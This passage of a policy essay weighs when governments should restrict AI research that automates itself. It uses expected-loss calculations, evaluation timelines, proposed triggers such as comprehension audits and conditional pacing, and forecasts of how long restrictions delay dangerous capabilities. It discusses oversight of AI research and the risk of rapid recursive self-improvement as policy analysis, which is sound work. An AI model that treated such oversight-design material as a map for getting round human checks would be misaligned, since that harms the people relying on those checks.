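A government can gather evidence without delaying its decisions. Companies can file reports and evaluators can run tests while Congress debates a bill, or even while a pacing rule is in force. The only drawback then is the money and effort needed to gather the evidence. Delay is a further drawback if the government puts off a decision until the evidence arrives, and if acting later does less good than acting now.

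People who say "we need more evidence" can still disagree about what a government should do. Some want it to start requiring reports, and others want it to do nothing until somebody else produces the evidence.

### The price of waiting in the worked example

In the worked example, where the threshold is 12.5%, the signal with 70% sensitivity and a 20% false-alarm rate can change the decision only if the prior is between about 4% and 28%.

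Those limits follow from the strength of the signal. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 3.5, just enough to raise a 4% prior to the threshold. Silence multiplies the odds by 0.375 (30% divided by 80%), just enough to lower a 28% prior to the threshold. Outside this range, the government has no reason to wait for the signal. With a prior of 2% it should carry on, and with a prior of 40% it should restrict today. Only a stronger signal could justify waiting at 40%. If the signal missed 10% of real dangers instead of 30%, silence would lower the probability of danger from 40% to about 8%, which is below the threshold.

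Inside the range, the answer depends on what the delay costs. Suppose that restricting a real danger only after the signal arrives loses 30 + x units instead of 30, because the danger has had longer to grow. At a 10% prior, a government that waits faces four possible outcomes:

| Outcome of waiting | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger, alarm, late restriction | 7% | 30 + x |
| Real danger, silence, no restriction | 3% | 100 |
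| No danger, alarm, needless restriction | 18% | 10 |
| No danger, silence, no restriction | 72% | 0 |

The expected loss from waiting is 6.9 + 0.07x. If the government decided today, it would carry on, with an expected loss of 10, so waiting is better as long as x is below 3.1 / 0.07, or about 44.

At a 20% prior, restricting today is the best choice without more evidence, with an expected loss of 14. On-time restriction prevents 70 units of loss when the danger is real. If delay would reduce that benefit by x units, waiting for evidence has an expected loss of 11.8 + 0.14x, which is lower than 14 only when x is below about 16. A government with a 20% prior should therefore not wait if the delay would destroy more than about 22% of the benefit, while one with a 10% prior could accept losing up to 63%.

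The same calculation for other priors shows that patience makes most sense near the threshold:

| Prior | Best choice today | Largest x at which waiting still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Carry on | 16 |
| 10% | Carry on | 44 |
| 12.5% | Either | 50 |
| 15% | Restrict | 35 |
| 20% | Restrict | 16 |
| 25% | Restrict | 4 |

The limits at 5% and 20% are equal, but misjudging the delay hurts a government only at 20%. At 5% it would carry on anyway, so if the evidence comes too late to be useful, it can ignore the alarm and be no worse off. At 20%, waiting means giving up protection it already had good reason to want, and if x turned out to be 40, waiting would raise its expected loss from 14 to 17.4.

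A government above the threshold can also restrict now and lift the restriction if the signal does not appear. Suppose a needless restriction causes a loss of 2 units instead of 10 if the government lifts it early. At a 20% prior, this plan has an expected loss of about 13.1, compared with 14 for restricting regardless of the signal. It also has a lower expected loss than waiting if x is more than about 9. The plan works less well if the restriction stops the development that would have produced the signal, or if officials find it hard to lift. An expiry date in the law would help with the second problem.

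Acting late may also lead to worse policy. IFP warns that if serious risks appear before the government has prepared, public pressure could produce badly designed or draconian measures, such as a ban on AI data centers. If haste doubled the cost of a needless restriction from 10 units to 20, the largest tolerable x at a 10% prior would fall from 44 to about 19.

Nobody has measured x. To illustrate the conversion with an invented figure, if each quarter of delay caused a loss of 8 units, a government at 20% could wait almost six months and one at 10% could wait more than 16 months.

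### How quickly evidence can arrive

Recent experience gives some idea of how long each step takes:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Companies' internal risk summaries under California's SB 53 | Usually every three months |
| Notice of a material change under ARI's proposal | Four business days |
| One METR time-horizon evaluation | At least one to two weeks |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic | Eleven weeks |
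| Federal survey of AI companies after the 2023 executive order | About three months |
| New York's RAISE Act, from signing to taking effect | Just over a year |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 | Still pending at least 15 months later |

Checking a report takes time, but acting on an unchecked report can be worse than waiting. In a review published on May 8, METR judged that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that research might accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. A government that relied on the report in March would have acted sooner, but on an argument that METR later judged inadequate.

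Some evidence never arrives. METR says it lacks the capacity to test every notable model, and in the spring of 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. An official who put off acting until a particular model's result came out might have waited indefinitely.

How much a quarterly report can show depends on the pace of change. According to METR, the length of task that the best AI systems could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Faisal, citing the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, reported that the latest doubling time is about 3.6 months.

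| Doubling time | Quarterly readings per doubling | Growth between two readings |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 2.3 | 1.3-fold |
| 3.6 months (latest figure) | 1.2 | 1.8-fold |
| 2.3 months (the older pace tripled) | 0.8 | 2.4-fold |
| 1.2 months (the latest pace tripled) | 0.4 | 5.7-fold |

Quarterly reports were therefore reasonably frequent at the old pace, but they are barely frequent enough now. If progress became three times as fast as it is now, AI systems would go through more than two doublings between reports.

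The problem is worse for a government that wants to detect acceleration. Two readings give only one growth rate, so it takes at least three to show that the rate has changed. At the latest pace, time horizons would more than triple in the six months between the first and third quarterly readings, but would grow by less than half in the two months between the first and third monthly readings.

Monthly reports would help more with some measures than with others. A single time-horizon estimate can be uncertain by a factor of several in either direction, so the difference between two monthly estimates could easily be noise. Companies can count computing use, defects in AI-written work and staff numbers much more precisely. It would make sense to collect those figures monthly and run the slower evaluations whenever a company has an important new model.

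The 3.6-month figure is somewhat uncertain. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis barely changed METR's doubling times, but it could not test whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the estimates. Naam reports that the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend. If progress on real research is what matters to the government, quarterly reports may still be adequate, and waiting may do less harm than the benchmarks suggest.

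Other evidence suggests that waiting could soon become more expensive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of AI progress. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms also takes both compute and labor. If the two matter equally, research labor would have to become about four to nine times as productive (the square of the speed-up in algorithms). Productivity would then have to keep rising, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.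 Cotra's rough guess for today is tenfold.

If AI's help stopped growing, the pace of AI progress would fall back, and a government that had waited would have lost little. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra says a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation depends heavily on data from one company, but if it has even a modest chance of being right, a government should expect the later months of a delay to do more harm than the early ones.

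Getting from a change inside a company to a new law takes much longer than the interval between reports. A change that happens just after one quarterly report won't be reported for three months, and analysis could then take two to eleven weeks. By then, at the most recent growth rate, AI time horizons would be about two to three times as long as when the change happened. If Congress took another year to pass a law, time horizons would grow a further tenfold. Moving from quarterly to monthly reports would save at most two months. Granting an agency legal authority before the evidence arrives, so that it can act without a new law, could save a year or more.

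### Deciding on the response beforehand

Legal authority is of little use if nobody has decided what evidence would justify using it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI publish measures of research automation, but neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits. Anthropic reports that by August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of its research and development. Nobody has said what should happen if the share that Claude leads rises from 26% to 50% next quarter.

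Anthropic's safety policy does set a threshold for the overall pace of progress, which it calls "dramatic acceleration." As Cotra explains, the threshold is met if capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. A government could borrow the definition, but it shouldn't rely on the company to decide when the threshold is met, because a company under commercial pressure could prolong a disagreement over whether progress is 1.9 or 2.1 times as fast.

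Bodkin and colleagues propose a trigger that does not depend on measuring how fast research is moving. Independent auditors would choose an experiment, a change to training or some other piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If they couldn't, work on that piece would stop, along with any release that depended on it, until they could. After repeated failures, the whole team would temporarily lose its authority to release its work. These audits would directly test human oversight, the unknown that matters most to the decision. But a company's staff could pass every audit while its research was accelerating dangerously, so a government would still need some measure of pace.

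IFP's conditional version of "pacing" is a broader way to settle the response early. CAISI would consult AI companies, chip makers and outside evaluators, then write guidelines that specify:

- which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold
- how much human oversight each kind of research needs
- what should happen if a company crosses a threshold
- how to move researchers and computing power to other work while keeping the companies commercially viable

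The resources taken out of risky research could go into safety research, wider use of existing AI, and protecting society against AI-enabled attacks. IFP stresses that AI research might still move much faster after this shift than it does today. It thinks the government should have a plan ready, but does not think that current automation justifies the shift.

The conditional form could help people with very different priors agree without first settling their argument about the future. Someone who expects self-acceleration to stall thinks that no company will cross the threshold, so she gives up very little by agreeing to the commitment. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion gets the restriction in the cases where she thinks it is necessary.

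The proposal would save less time than it could, because crossing a threshold would only trigger "consideration" of moving resources. Officials could spend months considering it while companies lobbied them. A law could instead move the resources automatically after, say, 30 days unless a named official stopped the move and published the reasons.

The threshold for a firm trigger may be wrong. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract danger that people fear. A company might cross the line harmlessly, or become dangerous without crossing it. Reviewing thresholds often and letting officials act on other evidence too is a better response than having no thresholds, which would force officials to choose one in the middle of a crisis.

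### When calls for evidence are a delaying tactic

Industries facing regulation have often asked for more proof to postpone it. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares three statements that are hard to tell apart once their subjects are removed. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. In 2024 several members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill, arguing that current evidence did not justify its precautions.

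The resemblance is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the recent argument is wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so more studies would not have changed a sensible decision. The evidence on self-acceleration is much less settled. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, forecasters with no obvious commercial interest gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of more than 100. The historical cases also include only dangers that proved real. A list of technologies that people once feared and now use safely would suggest the opposite lesson.

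The paper more usefully distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because reporting, registration and outside assessment would produce the missing evidence.

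This matches the distinction between costly and early measures. It also answers the objection that the evidence is too thin to justify a reporting rule. A company can't reasonably raise that objection while keeping the best evidence confidential, as Anthropic did with much of what METR saw.

Casper and colleagues also consider the worry that information from reporting rules could lead to stricter regulation later. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people. Their reply assumes officials will respond sensibly to what they learn. A company has more reason to worry if it expects officials to overreact to a single false alarm.

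Many people who ask for more evidence before burdensome measures are not trying to delay anything. Casper and colleagues criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers, partly for not disclosing that five of them had industry affiliations. But the article's central claim, that highly committal policy needs strong evidence, is close to Casper and colleagues' own view of substantive rules. The failure to disclose was a serious fault, but the two groups disagree less about policy than the criticism suggests.

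To separate honest caution from delay, it helps to ask officials which result would justify acting and when it is likely to arrive. For example, an official might say she would support a pacing rule if two evaluators found by June that progress had doubled. She is waiting for information, whereas an official who can't name any such result has already decided not to act.

### The evidence dilemma

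The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 30 countries, calls governments' position an "evidence dilemma." If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make the risk impossible to reduce. The responses it describes include policies that trigger specific protections when new evidence of risk appears, as conditional pacing would, and requirements that developers show a model is safe before releasing it.

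Under the usual approach, development continues while the evidence on safety is unclear. Requiring developers to prove safety first shifts the burden of uncertainty onto them, because development stops until the evidence is clear, and a model that is actually safe may wait a long time. Which default is better depends on the prior and the losses, as in the worked example.

The losses from restriction could be very large. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. If AI-developed treatments could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying the treatments by three months would result in about 1.5 million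 deaths, which lifting a pause later could not undo.

This is a strong argument against treating a needless pause as a minor inconvenience. It applies less to restrictions that cover only automated AI research, because hospitals and drug companies could keep using existing models. Under IFP's plan, they might even get more computing power. The calculation also leaves out the danger the restriction might prevent, and Amodei himself concludes that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

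Competition also complicates the choice. Amodei wrote in November that pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Lifland believes making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the current American lead over China. A domestic slowdown is much more attractive to someone who expects the safety work to take only a year or two.

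### How much time a restriction buys

The case against waiting holds only if acting sooner would delay the danger by a useful amount. On November 30, 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued.

Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model put the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The likely reason is that Anthropic's researchers can keep improving algorithms during the six weeks, so the training run starts later but with better methods. The model also compared this with waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop more capable ones:

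| Restriction | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About two weeks | About four weeks |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | About two months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Those for the longer period generously assume that the period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The forecasters also favor much stronger restrictions, though the finding that a six-week delay gains three days weakens the case for calling a short training delay a major step.

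The estimate covers only how far the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. Anthropic could use the six weeks to fix security problems or improve its monitoring, which might reduce the danger even if those capabilities arrived on almost the same date.

A small effect on timing weakens the case for rushing into this kind of restriction. If acting today would delay the danger by three days, waiting a month for a better reason to act can't lose much more than those three days. The 70-unit benefit from the worked example shouldn't be applied to such a measure. An official comparing restrictions should estimate how long each would delay the danger and what people could do with that time, not how long companies would have to stop work.

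Three days is also too short for even one time-horizon evaluation, which takes METR at least one to two weeks. Waiting periods are better for gathering evidence because evaluators can test the new model before it contributes to the next one. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day period, which would leave just enough time for one such evaluation if nothing went wrong. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for legislation, and an investigation as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would fit only toward the upper end of that range. His proposal would also let a qualified agency extend the period substantially. If the agency did so while a test was unfinished, it would be restricting AI development and gathering evidence at the same time.
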